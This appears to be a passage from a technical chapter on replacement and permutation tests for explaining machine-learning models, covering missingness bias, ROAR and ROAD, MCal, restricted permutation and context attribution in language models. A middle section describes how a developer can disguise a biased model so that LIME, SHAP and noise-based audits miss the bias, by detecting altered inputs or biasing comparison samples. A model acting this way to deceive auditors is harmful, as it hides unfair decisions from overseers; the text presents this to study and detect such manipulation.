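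The problem can also affect real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature ranked high in ordinary permutation importance, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest on the shuffled data. An analyst who used the first ranking to select columns might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher in the second. However, the low rank doesn't show that the original forest ignored temperature, since the new forest could use related columns, such as the month, instead.

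### Masked scans that look healthy

*Missingness bias* is a systematic shift in a model's predictions when a tester masks parts of its input. One example is the flatworm photograph from an earlier section, which a classifier labelled "crossword". The shift can be less obvious in medical images, because the wrong answer is a plausible diagnosis.

Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but when they covered irrelevant regions with black patches, the answer changed to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking also pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, uncovered.

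A replacement test on this classifier can mislead the tester in several ways. If masking a patch of ordinary tissue changes the answer from "tumor" to "healthy", the tester may conclude that the classifier treated that tissue as evidence of a tumour. Masking the tumour itself also gives "healthy", which seems to prove that the classifier was using it, but masking a patch of the same size elsewhere might have had the same effect. On a healthy scan, the answer stays "healthy" whatever the tester masks, so every region seems irrelevant.

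To measure the shift, Sridhar and colleagues compare the share of predictions in each class on masked and unmasked inputs, using the KL divergence of the masked shares from the unmasked ones. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the divergence was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with patches of the average colour. A two-class model that divides unmasked images evenly would reach 0.170 by putting 78% of the masked images in one class, and 0.097 by putting 72% there. In a table of breast cancer data, the divergence was 0.102 when column averages replaced the missing values and 0.213 with XGBoost's built-in support for missing values. In the two-class example, 0.213 is equivalent to putting 81% in one class.

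According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, transformers have much less missingness bias than ResNet-50, but they still have some. On the chest X-rays, blocking the transformer's access to the masked patches gave a divergence of 0.150, only slightly better than painting them black.

Some of the measured shift would occur even with an ideal classifier, because the mask hides evidence. If 70% of scans are healthy and a mask covers nearly everything, the best guess for every scan is "healthy". An ideal classifier would then have a divergence of $\ln(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$ without reacting to the mask itself. The figures for X-rays and breast cancer therefore combine the effect of lost evidence with the effect of the mask itself. The brain scans are stronger evidence of a false response, because the tumour was still visible when the answer changed.

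### Biased models that pass the test

Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this by combining a biased model $f$ with a harmless one, $\psi$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To decide which model should answer, they trained a random forest to tell real records from copies altered the way LIME or SHAP alters them. For LIME, they added Gaussian noise to every column. The altered records are easy to recognize because a column that should contain 0 or 1 may contain 0.37.

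They tried this on three public data sets. One covers 6,172 defendants scored by the reoffending risk system COMPAS, another covers crime in 1,994 US communities, and the third covers 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used only race on the first two and only gender on the third. The harmless models instead used a decoy column, which was invented and unrelated to race on the first two data sets. The table gives the results with one decoy.

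| Data | Method the model was built to fool | Cases where race or gender lost first place | Agreement with the biased model on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards, although race still decided the prediction. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. With two decoy features, race was no longer the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. The disguise used against SHAP also changed the model's behaviour on real records. In the communities data, a quarter of the disguised model's predictions differed from the biased model's, so the disguise had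 removed part of the bias it was meant to hide.

The detector doesn't have to be perfect. Slack and colleagues measured its quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it catches with the share of records it flags that really were altered. LIME failed almost completely once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias from it completely. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results.

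Simple replacement tests can fail on these models too. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten of the disguised models and applied two common scores that correspond to the two arms of a replacement test. One adds noise to the supposedly important column, and the other adds it to supposedly unimportant ones. A score failed on a model if it did not rate race or gender above every decoy. The first score failed on three of the ten models, and the second failed on seven. In one COMPAS model, noise in the race column changed the output by 0.006 on average, while noise in the decoy changed it by 0.035.

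The first score did worse than its three failures suggest, because the comparison covered only the decoys. Two of the COMPAS models that passed did not use the remaining columns on real records, but noise in those columns changed their output by about 0.07 on average, more than ten times as much as noise in the race column.

Making the noise weaker doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), a fuller account of the same research, gives an example with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that returns 1 when $x_1$ is above 0. At (2, 2), noise in $x_1$ changes the output only if it lowers the value by more than 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about three times in 100,000 draws, so $x_1$ looks irrelevant. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the altered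 points fall outside the clusters.

The disguise works only if the model can distinguish altered records from real ones. If race were statistically independent of the other columns, shuffling it would produce records with the same distribution as real data, and no detector could do better than guessing. A test that shuffles one column is therefore harder to evade than one that adds noise to all of them. Stronger correlations between race and the other columns make the disguise easier, because shuffling then creates more unusual combinations.

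A dishonest company can also tamper with the replacement distribution instead of the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) gave SHAP a biased set of comparison records that still looked like a fair sample. This cut the score of a sensitive column by up to 90%. An auditor who accepts replacement values from the audited company can be misled this way even if every altered record is realistic. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes a third approach, in which small random changes to the model's output scores shift both its fairness measures and its SHAP values.

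Researchers have proposed several ways to detect such manipulation, but according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), none can fully rule it out in the general case.

### Whether the result means what people think it means

For a single trained model, Hase and colleagues reject the common explanation of these errors, which is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. The tester changed only the replaced parts, so the replacement caused the output to change. Asking what the model would have done if its training data had included such inputs is asking about a different model.

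Their own objection is that people misunderstand the result. They call an explanation *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. Someone who reads that a word was important to a model expects to learn what the model learned about that word in training. They don't expect the score to depend on the random seed or the designer's choice of settings. But if the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, the model has learned nothing about it, and the seed and settings have much more influence on the output.

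In their example of a BERT model trained on single words, described earlier, every importance score depends on how the model responds to a lone mask token, which it was never trained to classify. Suppose two training runs both produce models that give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "dreadful" 0.02. The first model gives the mask token 0.5, and the second gives it 0.9. A word's importance is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the mask token replaces the word.

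| Word | Importance in the first run | Importance in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 | 0.98 − 0.9 = 0.08 |
| dreadful | 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 | 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 |

Both runs learned the same thing about the two words. But in the second run, "dreadful" looks eleven times as important as "superb", only because of how that run happens to treat a symbol that was absent from its training data.

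Hooker and Mentch's 100 networks differed most where there were no data, which directly supports part of this argument. Hase and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They compared ordinary BERT classifiers with ones also trained on masked text, and the scores were often very different. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the words found by random search fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs push a model to extreme confidence more easily, which makes the scores look better. But by their own reasoning these are different models, so the scores may also differ because the models rely on different words.

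The argument also depends on what people expect. Hase and colleagues describe this expectation without surveying anyone, and they accept that different groups may read the scores differently. The expectation seems right for someone who wants to know what a model learned. But an engineer who wants to know how an installed network will respond to a faulty camera has no reason to object if the answer depends on the random seed, because that network was trained with only one seed.

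Rawal and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour off the data manifold should not affect an explanation at all. Their rule would stop the disguised models from misleading an auditor, but it would also exclude the engineer's question.

### Models trained with mask tokens or on broad data

The mask-token example is less convincing for whole sentences because BERT was originally trained to fill gaps, so a sentence with one masked word is not entirely new to it. Hase and colleagues still count such a sentence as out of distribution because they compare it with the data for the final task.

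Their results suggest that this earlier training helps but isn't enough. Although the mask token did well in their comparison of replacements, BERT classifiers handled missing words much better after further training on altered text (described in the next section). This makes sense because BERT's original training masked only about 15% of the tokens, while a sufficiency test may remove 95% of them. The classifier built on top of BERT was also trained only on complete sentences. Once a classifier has trained on heavily masked text for its own task, its response to a mask token comes mostly from data, so the argument is much weaker.

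Large language models have read text with typing errors, blacked-out names and fill-in-the-blank exercises, so a single missing word is familiar to them, but heavier replacement can still change their answers. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions with some of the words replaced by "UNKWORDS". Even after they fine-tuned the model on altered questions, the mix of answers shifted by a KL divergence of 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on another. When a question no longer contains the facts needed to answer it, the model has to guess. If it tends to guess "A", the scores will partly reflect that tendency, which is the kind of influence Hase and colleagues object to.

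Broad training can also give a placeholder a meaning, as with the missing blood tests described earlier. If a language model that assesses loan applications has learned that people black out details they want to hide, it may lower an applicant's score when the address is blacked out. That drop isn't evidence that the address had counted in the applicant's favour. The argument about social misalignment doesn't cover this case, because the response comes from the training data and not from random starting weights.

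## Checks and repairs for unnatural replacements

A tester can catch many of these errors with a few extra runs of the model. These checks should come before any repair, because most repairs change either the model or the question the test answers.

### Cheap checks

The first check is to repeat the test with replacements that fail in different ways, such as a flat colour, noise and patches from other photographs. Similar results with all three suggest that the replacement's texture is not the cause of the result. All three still leave the outline of a box, which could be the cause, so the tester also needs the random regions described earlier. If the three results differ, the tester should report each one separately, because averaging them would hide the difference.

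Inspecting a random sample of the altered inputs takes even less work. In a table, the tester can count the rows that break an obvious rule. As examples of impossible rows, Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born. If shuffling the age column creates such rows, the tester can recalculate the importance of age without them. If the importance falls sharply, most of it came from the impossible rows.

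A row with 50 columns is hard to judge by eye, but a tester can measure how far the altered inputs lie from real ones. One way is to train a second classifier to tell the two apart, as Slack and colleagues did to disguise their biased models. If its AUROC on new inputs is close to 0.5, it can't distinguish altered inputs from real ones. A score close to 1 is a warning, but the second classifier may be detecting a faint difference that the tested model ignores. Another way is to measure the distance from each altered input to the nearest training input in the model's internal representation, as Picard and colleagues did. The tester then needs the same distances for unaltered test inputs for comparison.

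The model's predictions can also reveal a problem. For a classifier, the tester replaces random parts of a few hundred inputs and counts how often the model predicts each class. Suppose a tumour detector labels half of complete scans "healthy", but 80% of scans with a random quarter replaced. Lost evidence may explain some of that shift, but a shift this large from replacing only a quarter of the scan suggests that the replacement itself biases the model towards "healthy". The tester should repeat the check with different fractions replaced, because Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing.

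For a model that predicts a number, the equivalent check is to plot the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston house prices, which are in thousands of dollars. One house was worth 8.8 and the model predicted 6.0. To explain that prediction, SHAP ran the model on altered copies of the house's data, and for one of them the model predicted about −1000, or minus a million dollars. SHAP then gave the tax rate a score of 448 for this house.

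The size of the error can reveal unnatural replacements just as well. In the same model, shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Swapping each house's entire record with that of another random house would have raised an accurate model's error to about twice the variance, or 169. Lost information can't explain why shuffling one column raised the error more than swapping all of them would have.

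### Retraining on altered data

If altered inputs mislead a model because it has never seen any, an obvious remedy is to train on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, do this to compare explanation methods that score every pixel. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their procedure is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

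1. Train a classifier, then use the explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the 10% of pixels with the highest scores with the average colour of the data set.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time to average out random variation.

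The faster accuracy falls as pixels are removed, the better the explanation method. The test also includes two baselines, a random ranking of pixels and a ranking from a simple edge detector. Neither uses the model, so any useful explanation method should beat both.

The random ranking gave the clearest evidence that altered images can mislead a tester. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced by the average colour, the same network's accuracy was 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. A tester who saw only the 0.5% might have concluded that hardly any was left.

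Three standard methods (plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three image collections at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

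The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one that was explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may have carried the same information. The second possibility is a serious problem for a test of reliance. Suppose a model uses only the first of two identical columns, and an explanation correctly picks that column. When the column is removed, the retrained model learns to use the second one and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score.

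A simulation in the same paper, meant to support retraining, also shows how the two questions differ. It has 16 inputs, generated as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is zero for all but the first four inputs. The other 12 inputs therefore contain no information about the label. When Hooker and colleagues removed those 12 first, retrained models lost no accuracy, but the original linear model quickly got worse. They count this as a failure of testing without retraining. However, all 16 inputs share the disturbance $\eta$, so a linear model can use the 12 to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. That would make them suppressor variables, like the lighting sensor described earlier, and the original model really would rely on them.

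ROAR therefore measures how much usable information remains in the data after removal. This is useful for comparing explanation methods across a whole data set, but it can't test a claim about one prediction by one model. It also takes a lot of computation. The study tested 18 methods at five levels of removal, with five networks for each combination, so it had to train 450 networks for each image collection.

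### Masks that reveal the class

Later work found that ROAR scores also depend on factors other than the quality of the explanation, such as the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which proposes an alternative procedure called *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), illustrates the problem with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The retrained network can then learn that a flat patch on the left means "left". Because its accuracy stays high, ROAR gives the good explanation a poor score.

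The paper separates this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the one the tester wants, the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third cancels the second only if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. A flat colour that appears nowhere else gives the mask away completely, so the third term is zero. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object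 has gone.

ROAD fills the gap with the noisy average of neighbouring pixels described in an earlier section, which makes the mask harder to detect. The ROAD paper reports that, with this filling, rankings of explanation methods agree much better between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. The rankings also change little if the tester skips retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. Without retraining, ROAD tests the original model rather than a retrained one. But the original model has not been trained on filled images, so the result depends on the filling being natural enough.

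### The bias towards blurry masks

Even ROAD gives some masks better scores because of their texture. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half the pixels removed, retrained accuracy was 71.0% for the scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

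An explanation method can therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several explanation methods and retested them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Another smoothing filter, which gives each pixel the highest value in its neighbourhood, improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Some of the improvements were small.

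They also measured how blurry each map was by its total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. Across methods, total variation alone accounted for 82–95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and the level of removal. Hooker and colleagues had noticed in the original results that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the masks. But a good explanation might also select whole objects, and a correlation can't show whether the success came from the shape of the masks or the quality of the explanations.

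Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the score. In a replacement test, random regions of the same shape already control for this bias.

### The sign problem

Some methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, which blur doesn't explain. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute this largely to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels that counted strongly against the predicted class stay until the end, even though they may be very informative.

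This can happen with handwritten digits, because a seven contains a stroke that looks like a one. The stroke gets a positive score in images of ones and can get a negative score in images of sevens, so ROAR removes it from the ones and leaves it in the sevens. The stroke then appears only in sevens instead of in both digits, and a retrained network can use it to recognize sevens perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the removal makes such shared features more informative.

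They propose two changes. The first ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. The second keeps the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest and retrains the model, so higher accuracy is better. The table compares the second change with ordinary ROAR for Integrated Gradients, with 90% of the pixels removed in every case.

| Data | Random pixels removed | Highest-scoring 90% removed (ROAR) | Highest-scoring 10% kept |
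|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

In the ROAR column, the network receives only the 10% of pixels with the lowest scores. With these, it reached 97.0% accuracy on the digits, compared with 99.0% with complete images. Judged by ROAR alone, Integrated Gradients would seem worse than a random ranking, but the last column shows that its highest-ranked pixels are more informative than random ones.

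To save computation, Cai and colleagues also tried freezing the network and retraining only its last layer. This used a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which made it about 100 times faster. It also stays closer to the original model, because it tests whether the features the original network computes from the kept pixels can still separate the classes. But the last layer is new, so the result still doesn't show what the original network would have predicted.

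The evidence for these fixes is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Cai and colleagues treat it as a success that their rankings put Integrated Gradients first, as its theory predicts, but a benchmark is supposed to test such predictions. In one of their tests, where lower accuracy is better, Integrated Gradients also did no better than choosing pixels at random. When they removed the 90% of CIFAR-10 pixels with the largest Integrated Gradients scores, positive or negative, and retrained the last layer, accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 19.1% for random pixels.

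In replacement tests too, a part that counts against the model's answer is still one the model relies on. A tester who uses scores to choose the relevant parts should therefore include those with large negative scores.

### Counterfactual training

Retraining is less of a problem if the tester then uses the retrained model. Hase and colleagues propose *counterfactual training*, which prepares a text classifier for altered inputs. Each training batch contains the original texts and a second copy of each, with the same label but with all except a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens masked. The tokens are chosen at random because computing real explanations during training would take too long.

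Across six data sets, the models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on complete texts. But when Hase and colleagues removed random words from SNLI sentences, the models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than BERT models with ordinary training. The only significant difference that remained between forms of replacement was 2.23 points, between blocking attention and using zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were removed.

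Hase and colleagues argue that the worse explanation scores of these models, described in the previous section, are no reason to prefer ordinary training.

If the developer deploys the new model, the test applies to the model in use and, unlike ROAR, can be run on a single prediction. But if the old model is already deciding loan applications, testing a new one doesn't show what the old one relies on.

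Masked training can also teach a model to use evidence that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose that film reviews contain a star rating, and an ordinary classifier uses only that. Masked copies often lack the rating, so a classifier trained on them must also learn from words such as "superb". In a sufficiency test, "superb" alone may then be enough for it to predict the label, even if it still ignores the word whenever the rating is present. Ideally, its output on a masked text is the probability of the label given the remaining words, which is what conditional replacement estimates. Replacing "superb" while keeping the rating would show whether the classifier uses the word on complete reviews.

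### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, is meant to remove missingness bias, the drift towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on complete inputs and on copies with random parts masked, and save the logits for the masked copies.
2. Fit a correction $R(z) = Wz + b$, where $z$ is the list of logits, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. The fit makes the corrected prediction for each masked copy match the class that the model predicted for the complete input.
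3. Fit a separate correction for each fraction of missing parts, for example one for every sixteenth of an image.
4. During the test, apply the correction for the fraction closest to the one in the altered input.

In the simplest case, the correction adds a constant. Suppose the tumour logit is 2 higher than the healthy logit on a complete scan, and a black patch anywhere lowers the difference by 3. Covering ordinary tissue gives −1, so the model's answer wrongly changes to "healthy". Covering the tumour also removes evidence that contributed 4, which gives −5. Adding 3 to both results gives 2 and −2, so only covering the tumour changes the answer. This works because the patch has the same effect everywhere. If black patches near the edge lowered the difference by 1 and those in the centre by 5, no single constant could correct both.

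With two classes, the correction has six numbers to fit, and fitting took five seconds or less in the runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed. The loss function is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a poor solution. With 1,000 classes, the correction has about a million numbers and may overfit unless the tester uses a simpler form, such as one scale and one constant per class.

MCal greatly reduced the drift, lowering the KL divergences of 0.170 and 0.102 in the previous section to about 0.009 and 0.00002. Fine-tuning the model on masked data left divergences of 0.0056 to 0.0066 on the three medical tables, although it did best on the brain scans, with 0.0007. MCal's advantage seems to depend on having a separate correction for each fraction, since a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than fine-tuning.

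However, the divergence compares only how often each class occurs, so a model that ignored the scan and gave random answers in the right proportions would get a perfect score. Better evidence is that MCal raised accuracy on masked inputs at every fraction in the three data sets shown, and that the parts LIME and SHAP selected on the brain scans had better sufficiency scores.

Another problem is that the correction is always fitted to the model's answer for the complete input, even when the mask covers the tumour. It therefore learns to estimate that answer from the masked input, which can hide part of a real effect.

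MCal's results come from the original model plus a correction. MCal leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the corrected model is much closer to the original than a retrained network is. A tester should still report the uncorrected results, because they show what the installed model does with the altered input. MCal needs the model's logits, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Restricted permutation for tables

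In a table, the tester can avoid many impossible rows by shuffling only the part of a column that the other columns don't predict. Fisher and colleagues suggested this with ordinary regression. The tester predicts the column from the others, shuffles the prediction errors (the *residuals*) among the rows and adds them back. But a borrowed residual can push a value outside the column's range, for example giving somebody a negative age. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by changing the scale first:

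1. Replace every value with its *normal score*, the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. The median becomes 0, and the 84th percentile becomes 1.
2. Predict the normal scores of the chosen column from those of all the others.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the column's original units, using the same percentiles.

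Suppose height and weight are the only columns, and their normal scores have a correlation of 0.9. A patient at the 84th percentile for weight has a score of 1, so the predicted score for height is 0.9. If the patient gets a residual of −0.3 from another row, the new score is 0.6, so the new height is the 73rd percentile of the heights in the table. This height fits the patient's weight and can't be outside the range of real heights.

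The method assumes that the columns have a *Gaussian copula*: once every column is on the bell-curve scale, the columns also follow a bell curve jointly, so the points for any two of them form an elliptical cloud. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that under this assumption the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. The assumption fails if, for instance, the points form a cross because the second column always equals the first or its negative. The regression then predicts 0 for every row, and shuffling the residuals puts points in the empty spaces between the arms of the cross. Yes-or-no columns don't fit the assumption well either, because they have only two values to spread over the bell curve.

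Borgonovo and colleagues also tried *knockoffs*, artificial columns built so that swapping a column with its knockoff doesn't change the joint distribution of the data. They generated the knockoffs on the bell-curve scale and converted them back. Under the same assumption, the converted columns are guaranteed to be valid knockoffs.

They tested both methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten-column formula, with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling again overstated the importance of both columns to a random forest. With either restricted method, the results for the linear model and the neural network were close to the true values, while those for the forest varied more.

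The "true values" here differ from Hooker and Mentch's ranking by coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues use conditional importance, which puts $x_1$ far below $x_3$ and even below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. Restricted permutation also lowers the importance of $x_1$ in the linear model, although unrealistic rows caused no problem for that model. Restricted permutation therefore both reduces extrapolation and changes the measure from marginal to conditional importance.

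Another of their measures comes closer to the marginal question while staying near real data. It shifts each value only to the ends of a narrow interval and records how steeply the prediction changes. By this measure, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were as important as $x_3$, which matches the coefficients. However, small shifts can miss a dependence that appears only with large ones.

The two restricted methods disagreed on the Boston house prices. Ordinary shuffling of the column for land zoned for large plots had raised the regression's squared error by about 220, while shuffling only the residuals raised it by 0.72 and using knockoffs raised it by 54. Under the assumptions in the proofs, both restricted methods estimate the same quantity, so a gap this large means that at least one assumption failed or one estimate was poor. In the plot of predictions, ordinary shuffling had produced a long tail of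 extreme prices, and shuffling only the residuals removed most of it.

Neither method changes the model, so the results describe the original one. But as with any conditional replacement, a result close to zero doesn't show that the model ignores the column.

### What to report

A reader can judge a replacement test only if the report includes the following:

1. The claim, the exact version of the model, and any retraining or correction before the test.
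2. The replaced parts, with their size and shape.
3. The replacement distribution, including its scale, the number of draws and whether the new content depends on the kept parts.
4. The results for at least two kinds of replacement, including any that disagree.
5. Several altered inputs, chosen at random.
6. A measure of how far the altered inputs are from real ones, with the same measure for unaltered test inputs.
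7. The mix of predicted classes, or the range of predicted values, before and after replacing random parts.
8. The output changes for both arms of the test and for random parts of the same size and shape, with their uncertainty.
9. For any repair, the results with and without it, and the model's accuracy on complete inputs in both cases.

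## Running the test on language and vision-language models

Most of the models described so far return a score for one of a few classes. A chat model generates text from a prompt that can run to thousands of words. The input parts to test are instructions, retrieved documents, earlier turns of a conversation, images, or the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Because the output is text rather than a single score, the tester first has to decide what counts as a change in it.

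### Measuring a change in generated text

One option is to hold the answer fixed. The tester records the model's answer to the full prompt, alters one part of the prompt, and calculates how probable the same answer now is. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the average fall in log-probability is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C^{(i)})\right],$$

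where $C$ is the original prompt, $C^{(i)}$ is the prompt with part $i$ altered or removed, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses this measure to find which earlier steps led an AI agent to take an action. It involves no random sampling, but it requires access to token probabilities.

Averaging log-probability over the whole answer can hide a large change in the one word that matters. If an answer has 12 tokens and altering a passage cuts the probability of the date from 0.9 to 0.09, the date's log-probability falls by 2.3, but the average falls by only 0.19 if the other tokens don't change. *Cited but Unused* compared outputs with and without the retrieved passages to tell whether answers came from the passages or from memory. Measuring at the disputed value gave an average AUROC of 0.79 across six models, compared with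 0.67 over the whole sentence. A fixed answer is also context for its own later tokens, so once it contains "1977", a second mention of 1977 stays probable whatever the passages contain.

Turning the drops into shares can make a negligible effect look important. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) ignores negative drops, divides the positive ones by their total, and counts a part as a source if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of parts. If any drop is positive, at least one part will qualify, even if every drop is tiny. A tester who reports shares should also report the drops.

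Alternatively, the tester can let the model answer again and compare the two answers. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both the fall in log-probability and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For a factual question, counting how often the model gives each possible fact is usually clearer. Either way, the tester needs repeated answers to the unaltered prompt for comparison. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers to control questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

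### Replacing facts in retrieved passages

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. As described earlier, deleting a passage is a poor way to find out whether an answer came from it, because the model may have the same fact from another passage or from memory. *Cited but Unused* replaces the fact with a false one instead, so that the passages and the model's memory support different answers:

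1. Ask a question with the retrieved passages, and find a number, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the number is also in the question.
2. Replace the number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask again. If the answer contains the false number, it came from the passages. If it contains the original, it came from memory. If it contains neither or both, leave the case undecided.

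The study used 800 factual questions with five passages each. Among the decided cases, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. This share generally rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, reaching 13.3% for the 14B model. In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the 7B model answered 1977 and cited three of the passages. The four larger models included citations in 89–100% of their answers from memory, so a citation did not show that the answer came from a passage.

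An early version of the test left the titles unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still reveals the original year after its text is changed to say 2029, so a model that reads the year from the title seems to be using its memory. When the researchers edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. For the same model, it was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so part of the higher rate reflects how implausible the replacement was. A false value close to the true one better measures how much the model ordinarily relies on the passages.

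### Answers from memory and from other copies

Running a model without the passages shows whether it can answer from memory, but is a poor guide to whether it uses the passages when it has them. Even if the answer stays the same without them, the model may still have relied on them. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of those 220 cases.

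The substitution test is limited too, because it can't measure how much the passages and the model's memory each contributed to the original answer, when both supported the same date. If the model follows a false date, this shows only that the passages determine its answer when they conflict with its memory.

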